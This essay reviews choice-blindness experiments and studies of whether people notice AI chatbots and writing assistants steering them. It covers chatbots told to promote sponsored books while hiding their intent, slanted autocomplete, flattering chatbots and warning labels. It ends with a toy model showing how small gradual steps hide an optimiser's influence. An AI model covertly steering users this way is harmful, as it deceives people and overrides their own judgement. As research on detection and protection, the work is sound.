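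Returning to a question after a year could help a person notice that her opinion has changed, if she remembers the old one. She could compare the two opinions without having watched the change happen, like the participant who shut her eyes while the picture changed. That participant had memorised the picture first, but people seldom memorise their opinions. If they reconstruct the old opinion from the new one, a longer gap doesn't improve the comparison. Poor memory of the starting point is therefore more likely to be the main obstacle to noticing a change in one's values than the gradualness that hides a change of colour.

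Opinions may also be easier than shades to remember in rough terms. Someone who remembers only that they were against a policy can notice that they now support it, just as someone who remembers only yellow should be able to notice a change to purple. Such a rough memory would not help them notice a move from mild to strong support. Nor would it help if their memory of which side they were on had itself shifted, as happened to the students in the busing experiment.

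People's actions also reveal their values to others. The woman might sign a petition, argue with her brother at dinner or stop giving to a campaign she used to support. Her brother, who last discussed the policy with her a year ago, may notice at once the change she has missed, provided that he remembers her old view correctly and hasn't been reading the same feed. Her husband is less likely to notice because he hears her opinion every week, and each week's version sounds much like the last.

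## Whether people notice when their own answers are replaced

The woman and her brother can rely only on their memories of what she used to think. Experiments on choice blindness avoid this problem. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your recorded choice or answer with a different one. Because the researchers make the switch themselves, they know the original answer, the replacement, and when the record changed. The original answer is only minutes old, so the person has had little time to forget it.

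### From photographs to political surveys

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues introduced the method in 2005. A researcher showed people two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some rounds, the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at the faces, according to Lumen Learning's textbook page *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), people reported only 13% of the swaps. In most other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

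It is easy to confuse two strangers' faces, but people might be expected to recognise their own moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people walking through a park:

1. Each person rated 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.
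2. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the person folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning.
3. The ratings stayed where they were. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.
4. The researcher asked the person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, repeated each position back and asked for the reasons behind it.

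Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered more answers at once. Late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked voters which of two coalitions they favoured and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the two. While each of 113 people filled in the form, the researcher secretly filled in another that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the original, altering about seven answers per person. The researcher and the voter discussed some of the answers and added them up to see which coalition the answers favoured, and the voter again said how they intended to vote. Another 47 people did the same with their real answers.

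### What people noticed at the time and what they claimed afterwards

In the moral survey, people objected on the spot to 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, then showed people the trick and asked whether they had suspected anything like it. These questions added between 8% and 11% for principles (the paper gives both figures) and 1.4% for issues. Hall and colleagues think the final question, if anything, leads too many people to say they noticed, because saying so spares them from admitting that they argued against their own view. Even with these claims counted, 69% of people had accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

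Asking afterwards made a much bigger difference in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). In this study, 32 people in Singapore chose between faces on a computer, which swapped the chosen face five times. People reported 17% of the swaps while explaining their choices, and 12 people reported at least one. When asked in a questionnaire whether they had noticed any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps. Finally, the researchers told people that the computer had swapped faces for one of two groups, and 26 of the 32 said they had been in the group with swaps.

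Some of the 26 may have been guessing, since the question described the trick. The earlier question mentioned only problems, so most of the 12 who described swaps in response had probably noticed something. Counting only on-the-spot objections would have missed them.

The Swedish voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 47% of the voters corrected none. Those who made corrections said that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, only one person suspected them of altering her answers. People in the moral survey who corrected answers also thought the errors were their own.

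### Noticing and saying nothing

People who see a wrong answer on their form may keep quiet out of politeness, or trust the researcher over their own memory. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with swapped faces that tested the effect of this trust.

In the first experiment, a fake Windows error interrupted the task for some of the 77 students. An actor playing a researcher fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the unskilled researcher clicked a button to say they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed reliably. In the other two experiments, people also reported the first swap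 more often if they had heard or read something that cast doubt on the researchers' competence, but again the effect soon faded.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, that people report it only if it is strong enough, and that trust in the researcher raises this threshold. In the second and third experiments, people who doubted the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that had never happened. This suggests that doubt made them more willing to report swaps, not just better at noticing them. Most people who doubted the researchers still missed or accepted the swaps.

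Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, found a similar pattern when they altered people's comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 election. People who answered on paper corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed, while those who answered online corrected 41%. The researchers suggest that people can easily believe a website has saved an answer wrongly, but have no experience of pen marks moving on paper. But the online version also told people to check their answers in case the order of the questions had influenced them, and it didn't ask them to defend each answer aloud.

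*Restoring sight in choice blindness* claims most strongly that people notice swaps without reporting them. In two experiments with 41 and 23 people, a computer swapped the pictures people had chosen while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after swaps, whether or not they reported them, and the paper calls this conclusive evidence.

That conclusion goes too far. The researchers had expected no extra widening after swaps that people failed to identify even when asked at the end. If pupils widen after those swaps too, the widening may be a response to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. They also had few such swaps to examine, with pupil data from only 11 people in the first experiment.

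Deception may not be essential to the effect either. In *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues conclude that the method works without it, though they are unsure how widely its effects apply. So deference probably explains some of the missed swaps, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them.

### Whether the altered answer becomes the person's own

People who accept an altered answer often defend it well. In the moral survey, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, based on ratings of their transcripts by people who didn't know the original answers. But people can defend an answer without adopting it. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) switched people's financial choices in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*. When people missed a switch, 20% of their explanations implied a real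 change of preference, while 62% still fitted their original preference.

To check whether the swaps changed preferences, Taya and colleagues had people rate every face about six minutes after the choices. People rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.38 on a standardised scale after a swap, and by 0.68 when they had simply chosen and moved on. The swap weakened the average preference but did not reverse it. About two weeks later, 25 of the participants rated the faces again, and the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54, so no effect remained.

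Political attitudes may change for longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people rate policies on a tablet, then showed them four of their answers again. The tablet had switched two of these from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only stated each displayed position, while the other half also explained it. Everyone could change the displayed answers, and people corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the policies again on paper later in the session and about a week afterwards, still unaware of the trick.

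Their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers at both later points, and considerably more among those who had explained the answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Some of the shift could be ordinary drift, since people who let an altered answer stand may have held their original opinion loosely, and such opinions tend to change anyway. Drift is less likely to explain why the shift was larger among those who explained their answers, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. The most likely explanation is that people partly persuaded themselves by arguing for a position they believed was already theirs.

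It is less clear that such changes spread to a person's wider loyalties. In Sweden, voting intentions moved 15.9 points towards the altered result on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in the group whose answers the researchers had left alone. The paper's headline figure of 48% of voters willing to consider changing sides includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% switched firmly from one coalition to the other. They also gave their new intention minutes after explaining the false result to the researcher, so some may have wanted to appear consistent.

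Two later studies found no such effect. In the paper version of the American study, the altered answers made people look more moderate about the two candidates, and 94% of them explained why they were so open-minded. Yet they rated the candidates' competence as far apart as people with unaltered answers did. The online version had no reliable effect on people's overall preference between the candidates.

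Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the street version, 56 people missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, but nobody who had favoured a candidate switched to the other. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions didn't cover what mattered to them politically. In the online version, which 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

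The online result is weaker evidence about altered answers than its size suggests. Whatever answers people gave, they were told that an algorithm had matched them with the opposing candidate, and they may not have believed it. Even so, the evidence for a lasting effect concerns views on single issues, and the evidence for changed votes comes from one study that measured them immediately.

### Which answers are easiest to replace

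People are more likely to miss changes to answers they hold weakly. In the Argentine street experiment, the estimated chance of noticing an alteration rose from 14% for the mildest answers to 40% for the strongest. Online, each side was better at noticing changes on the issues central to its case, which were welfare and the economy for government supporters and corruption for opponents.

People sometimes miss a reversal even when their original answer was strong. Rieznik and colleagues write that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly, but their own figure of 40% in the street contradicts this. In the moral survey, people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9. Reversing a 9 moves the answer eight points, while reversing a 6 moves it two, so people may catch changes to strong answers partly because those changes are larger. In the Swedish voter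 study, however, the size of the change made no detectable difference.

People also can't judge how vulnerable they are from their general sense of conviction. Those who described their moral opinions as strong, or their political views as certain, were no better at noticing that their answers had been changed, though politically active people did better on current issues in the moral survey.

### Lower confidence as a possible trace

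People who miss a change might still feel less sure of the new answer. In the online Argentine experiment, participants saw four of their answers again. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, then said whether they wanted to change it. The researchers counted an alteration as undetected if the person didn't want to change the answer.

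Participants' confidence averaged 74.2 out of 100 for altered answers they did not detect, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues infer that part of the mind registers the deception without the person knowing.

There are simpler explanations. Some people may have noticed an alteration but not bothered to change it, and they would have been missed because the only sign of noticing was a wish to change the answer. Others may have judged the displayed answer on its merits, without any sense that it used to be different. For example, someone who favours a tax and reads that she mildly opposes it may find that answer slightly off and give it 74 instead of 80.

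People let changes stand more often when they held the original answer weakly, so the gap might also exist because they were unsure of those answers from the start. The comparison with unaltered answers of similar strength only partly deals with this, because a person can be certain of a mild opinion and nobody measured confidence before the alteration. Selection could also have the opposite effect, because people who doubted an altered answer usually asked to change it, which removed many of the least confident ratings from the undetected group. Measuring confidence in the same answers before and after altering them would help to settle this.

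In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Hall and colleagues secretly switched the jams or teas people had chosen. They reported that those who missed the switch were just as confident in their choice.

Even if the gap is real, it would be a poor warning sign. If confidence ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, someone who distrusted every answer she rated below 75 would catch about 52% of the alterations she had otherwise missed, but would also distrust about 39% of her genuine answers. She might also blame her doubts on a poor memory, as did the students who watched faces slowly change expression.

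### A false record compared with a changed mind

When researchers swap a person's answer, they change the record but not, at least at first, her attitude. If she misses the swap, she has failed to notice that the form doesn't match what she thinks. Someone who has been persuaded may have no such mismatch to notice, because persuasion changes the attitude rather than any record, and her present answer fits her present view. By week 60, the woman with the news feed could be entirely confident in her support for the policy, so she would not have low confidence as a warning sign, even if it reliably exposed swapped answers.

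We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often people miss real changes in their attitudes. The experiments make a change harder to notice than a real one because people have to trust their memory over a sheet of paper that seems to bear their own marks. They also make it easier to notice in some ways, since the original answer is minutes old and the change is sudden and often large.

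The 2018 study still shows a way to move someone, because a false belief about a past attitude changed the present one. Usually people rebuild a past attitude from their present one. Suppose the operator of the woman's feed showed her a page called "Your views so far" that gave her first rating as 55 instead of 35, and invited her to explain why she had always supported the policy. If she believed the page, she might talk herself into supporting the policy more strongly. To catch the deception, she would need to remember having opposed the policy, or have a copy of her first rating that the operator could not alter.

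## Whether people notice an AI system steering them

An AI system can change someone's mind in the course of its ordinary work, through the products it recommends or the sentences it suggests, without anything as unusual as a false record. In several experiments, researchers set up AI systems to push people in a chosen direction, then asked those people what they had noticed. Most of these experiments compared randomly chosen groups, so, as in the spanking study, the results show how far people moved on average but not which individuals moved.

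### Choosing a book with a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers had marked as "sponsored" a random fifth of the books each person saw. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

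Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
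| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference compared with random choice, which would have led people to pick one 20% of the time. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

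When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. When it had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. People who suspected bias could usually identify what the chatbot was promoting. On the search page, only 24.4% of the books named by people who reported bias were sponsored, hardly better than guessing. The search group's low score implies that about 12% reported bias, so a few people apparently report bias out of general suspicion.

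Comparing these percentages with those for the neutral chatbot gives only a minimum for how many people the chatbot moved without their noticing. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points, so it changed the choices of at least 34 people in every 100. Even if all 22 who reported bias were among them, at least 12 in 100 changed their choice and didn't report bias. The real number is probably higher, because some people who noticed the promotion presumably chose as they would have anyway. The same calculation gives no minimum for the chatbot that hid its intent, because it changed about 14 choices in 100 and about 15 people in 100 reported bias.

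The chatbots' tactics may explain why so few people noticed. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The two strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. These are only correlations, because the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation went along. A shopper wary of sales talk would listen for praise, and might not notice that the other books were described less favorably.

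### Suggestions while writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied a less obvious kind of influence. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue either for or against social media.

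In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant argued for social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The two versions of the assistant moved average opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

People who had used the assistant then said whether its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and whether it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Among those who probably disagreed with the assistant from the start, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced and about 20% said it had influenced them. Among those who probably agreed with it, 10% noticed the imbalance and 34% said it had influenced them.

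Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of both the slant and its effect. The evidence that they missed the slant is better, because most of the suggestions favoured one side and someone who called them balanced was usually wrong. But many of those who denied any influence may have been right, since a rise from 35% to 45% requires only 10 people in 100 to change their answer. The question about influence is also ambiguous, because someone who borrowed a phrase but kept her opinion could truthfully say that the assistant had inspired her argument.

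The study also produced some accidental evidence on whether people notice that their opinions have changed. The researchers had not measured opinions beforehand, so at the end they asked people what they had thought before taking part. The groups were chosen at random, so they should have started with about the same opinions, but the assistant shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Depending on which groups that figure compares, recalled opinions moved between about a third and two-thirds as far as current ones. Chance may have contributed to a difference this small, but we would expect to see it if people had partly rebuilt their old opinion from their new one.

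Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing in schools shifted people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A plain list of the assistant's arguments shifted them less.

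The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, opponents of testing were more common in this group than among participants overall, so the group's makeup is unlikely to explain its shift towards the assistant's side.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about one of four issues, such as fracking or the death penalty. The opinions of those who wrote with the AI assistant afterwards shifted towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not. Most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced (three-quarters of them, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*), and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. The average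 shift of nearly half a point makes it harder to believe that most of them were right, although the average would be much the same if a quarter of the group had moved by two points and the rest had not moved at all.

The preprint *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributes part of the effect to people working the assistant's views into their own writing. This explanation would fit the choice blindness experiments, in which people's attitudes shifted more when they had to explain an altered answer. But this explanation doesn't obviously account for the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, unless reading the suggestions changed what they typed.

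### Learning a bias by degrees

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studies something closer to gradual influence. In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were more sad. After each answer, people saw an AI's judgement, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time.

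Over 300 rounds, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer in each round drifted towards its bias. They answered "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of rounds and 61.4% in the last. The AI had learned from people who chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and had exaggerated their slight bias. The title calls this a feedback loop because the exaggerated bias then passed back to people.

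A second experiment tested whether people knew what had influenced them. The researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with three algorithms as partners. One algorithm was always correct, one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one was erratic. Working with the biased algorithm raised people's average error towards the right from 0.62 to 2.66 points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, and rated the biased one's influence about the same as the erratic one's. But by the researchers' measures, the biased algorithm had distorted people's judgement as much as the accurate one had improved it.

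Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. People may instead have overestimated the accurate algorithm's influence, because a given rating doesn't correspond to a known amount of influence. They may also find it easier to admit that they learned from an adviser who was right. Either way, they ranked the algorithms' influence incorrectly, even though they saw each algorithm's answers for 30 rounds.

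### People who felt the influence

In two other studies, people's reports matched what had happened to them more closely. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and personal circumstances. In this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% of the other participants. The group that received tailored arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

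They also reported feeling more influenced, although they rated the AI no more correct, trustworthy or likeable than the others did. So reported influence rose along with actual influence. The task made the influence fairly easy to notice, because people had written down a ranking minutes earlier and could see whether they had changed it.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and argue with a chatbot about four topics. In half the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which had instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. Before they learned this, people rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had this information. They could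 tell that one conversation was more persuasive than another without knowing why.

### Which of the four questions these measures answer

The table compares what each study measured.

| Study | Size of the shift | How researchers measured awareness | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% with a neutral chatbot | Asked about bias, then asked which books the system favoured | Source detection |
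| Jakesch and colleagues | 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations | Asked whether suggestions were balanced, and whether the assistant changed their thinking | Source detection and attribution |
| Williams-Ceci's team, in Dolan | Nearly half a point out of five | Asked about balance and influence | Source detection and attribution |
| Glickman and Sharot, dots | About 2 percentage points | Asked how much each algorithm influenced them | Attribution |
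| Rahman and colleagues | 59.2% reconsidered, against 35% | Asked how much the AI influenced them | Attribution |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale | Asked how persuasive each conversation was | Attribution, in part |

None of these measures records when people think they changed, and only the 2023 writing study has any evidence on whether they knew their opinion had changed.

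Researchers could fill this gap by building on the second experiment by Williams-Ceci's team, which had a record of each person's opinion from weeks earlier. After writing their essay, participants could try to reproduce that earlier answer, as the students in the spanking study did. Their errors would show how much of the change they had missed.

### Whether a warning protects

A warning should weaken influence that depends on people not noticing it, but in the book experiment, more than half of the group that was warned still chose a sponsored book. That group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of them.

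Their average detection score of 35.1% is strangely low, since the labels marked the answers. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to how the chatbot was arguing. Some may also have thought that a promotion isn't biased if the seller admits to it, in which case the question didn't measure what they knew.

The share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may still have helped somewhat. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

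Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing, but those participants' opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

A chatbot that flatters its users may be harder still to guard against. The Transmitter reports that people often describe such chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no warning. Others saw one of three banners above the conversation:

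- The plainest stated only that the chatbot was an AI.
- A stronger one added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.
- The strongest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plainest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective. These ratings were the experiment's closest measure of source detection. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

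The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger banners lowered the chatbot's objectivity rating by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations. They also lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but these reductions were not statistically significant. The confidence intervals for this belief include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, and the team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the warnings gave modest protection. It is more informative about amends, where the strongest banner almost certainly produced no increase as large as 0.15.

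Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flattery influenced them, which is the most a warning could have removed. That estimate has to come from earlier research, in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than non-flattering ones did.

The studies in which people felt the influence are weaker evidence on whether noticing it protects them. The people ranking stocks said they felt influenced only after they had made their second ranking, so the feeling came too late to protect them. Wei and colleagues told their participants about the sensors halfway through. The participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions did not clearly move less. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a difference. Everyone also learned about the sensors at the same point, so tiredness or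 practice might explain the lower ratings.

### A warning that made ChatGPT less persuasive

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a warning that did reduce influence. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

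Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources on the other side of politics from their own. A stronger warning also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to the opposing party, and included a photograph of him with one of its politicians. People with no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the milder warning moved 0.93 points, and those who read the stronger one moved 0.86, which was 28% less than those with no warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

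People who had read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards, they were less likely to say that ChatGPT had been persuasive. Here, this measure of attribution moved in the same direction as the real effect.

People who were warned still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who were not. The warning may have removed somewhat more than 28% of the real persuasion, because people selected for a mistaken belief, like the students selected for strong views on spanking, would probably have moved a little without being persuaded.

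ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so the warning made people less likely to accept accurate information. Distrusting a source doesn't help people tell good influence from bad.

### Why some warnings might work better than others

Part of the difference between the studies may be statistical. People chose sponsored books 34.4 points more often with Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one. A label as effective as the stronger political warning would have removed 28% of that, or nearly 10 points. The results for labels don't rule out a reduction of that size, so we can't conclude from them that labels work less well than political warnings.

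The content of the warning probably matters too. DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a group read a general notice about bias in AI models and companies' efforts to correct it. Both political warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this notice did, although ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group. People learned from the political warnings which way the AI leaned, so they knew which arguments to doubt. They also learned that it leaned against their own side, which gave them a reason to resist.

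Science News Explores compares the warning in the writing study to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice like that gives users neither the direction of a bias nor a motive to correct for it. The stronger banners on the flattering chatbot did give the direction, but the bias was in the user's favour, and someone who has just heard that she was right to be angry may not want to correct for it.

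Researchers could warn people that ChatGPT favours their own party, to test whether knowing the direction of a bias protects them or whether they also need a motive to resist it. If knowing the direction is enough, they should discount what ChatGPT says in their party's favour. If they discount it only when it favours their opponents, the protection comes from partisan hostility and would be little use against an optimiser they see as on their side.

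The form of the influence may also matter. ChatGPT made explicit claims over three rounds of conversation, so suspicious people had something to rebut. A writing assistant that finishes a sentence doesn't argue in the same way, and a chatbot that describes a rival book in one dull line gives the reader nothing to dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their banners didn't change that feeling.

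Warnings may also work mainly by lowering people's opinion of the source, whether or not they recognise an attempt to steer them. In the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot told some people that the AI's verdicts came from another person. These people changed their answer in about 17% of disagreements, compared with 33% among those who knew the verdicts came from an AI. Both groups saw verdicts from the same biased system, and neither knew it was biased. The banners on the flattering chatbot lowered trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which may have been too little to change what people concluded from the conversation.

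### Learning the truth afterwards

The book experiment also tested whether people stand by a choice once they know how a system influenced it. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ reliably. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again.

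After people learned the truth, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had met a persuasive chatbot. If 35 people in 100 had kept it at first, about 30 still did. Salvi and colleagues take the fact that most of those who had kept their book still did so as a sign that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction.

That reading is generous. About two-thirds of the participants had preferred a dollar to the book from the start, so they had shown little attachment to it. The others had to choose between the book and a dollar, but it would have been more informative to offer them the book they would have picked without the chatbot. A reader can think a novel is worth more than a dollar and still wish she had chosen another one. The debriefing also gave participants no reason to think the book was bad, since the researchers had marked the sponsored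 books at random in a catalogue drawn from readers' lists of the decade's best.

Persuasion does not explain all of the fall. The share who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, though it hardly changed among people who had used the search page. It fell by 5 points even among people who had seen the labels, so they evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

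Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the assistant's bias immediately after they wrote their essays, but this did not undo the shift in their opinions either. To correct for the assistant's influence, participants would have needed to know how much it had changed their opinions, and most didn't think it had changed them at all.

### What a single session leaves out

Most of these people dealt with the AI only once, and the book experiment typically took 11 minutes. Williams-Ceci's team doesn't know whether the shift it measured would last or whether repeated use would add to it. The drift in the face experiment shows that influence can build up over a few hundred rounds, but it doesn't show whether influence builds up over months.

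Some effects do last. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted two months. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own research in which flattering chatbots, over time, left people less satisfied with their dealings with others. Asking people months later to reproduce their original answers would show whether they notice changes like these.

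Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-5.2 and its rivals. Better models might be more persuasive, or their influence might be harder to notice. People may also become more suspicious, and Salvi and colleagues expect detection to improve as shoppers learn that chatbots can be used to sell them things.

Short experiments also favour strong influences, because weak ones don't show up in a single session. The woman's news feed, for example, added only half a point a week. If readers' answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, a one-week study would need about 6,300 readers with the feed and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of these experiments was nearly large enough to detect an effect that small, but a company with millions of readers could measure it easily.

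## Whether an optimiser makes its influence harder to notice

A company that can measure a half-point shift across millions of readers can hide its influence without meaning to. Suppose it tests two versions of a message. Each persuades 10% of the readers who don't notice that someone is trying to steer them, and none of those who do. If 40% of readers notice the attempt in the first version and 10% notice it in the second, the first persuades 6% of all readers and the second persuades 9%. The company keeps the second because it persuaded more people, without having asked readers what they noticed.

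The selection argument is that an optimiser's repeated testing favours influence that goes unnoticed. It applies when some versions are easier to notice than others, noticing lowers the result that the optimiser measures, and the optimiser keeps whatever scores best. Similarly, when birds eat the moths they can see, the moths that match the bark survive.

The average effect of a message can be written as

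*effect = m(1 − qd)*

where *m* is how far it moves people who don't notice the attempt, *q* is the share who notice, and *d* is the share of the effect that noticing removes. In the example *d* is 1, because readers who noticed were not persuaded at all. If *d* is close to 0, hiding gains the company almost nothing.

A reader who realises after a year that a feed has been steering her may cancel her subscription, but an operator who scores each story by that week's clicks will not connect the loss to any story. This scoring favours messages whose influence goes unnoticed for a week, but gives the operator no incentive to hide it for longer.

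### How much small steps could hide

Slow change blindness suggests that moving people gradually might be one way to escape notice. A toy model shows what this would require. An operator wants to move a reader by 30 points, as the news feed moved the woman from 35 to 65, and can choose the size of each step, *s*. The reader notices any given step with probability 0.01*s*², whatever happened at earlier steps. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that she notices none of the steps is

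*P(unnoticed) = (1 − 0.01s²)^(30/s)*

If the operator moves her in ten steps of 3 points, she has a 9% chance of noticing each step and a 39% chance of noticing none of them. With sixty steps of half a point, the chance of noticing each step falls to 0.25%, and the chance of noticing none rises to 86%. Halving the step size cuts the chance of noticing each step to a quarter but only doubles the number of steps, so smaller steps make the operator's influence harder to notice.

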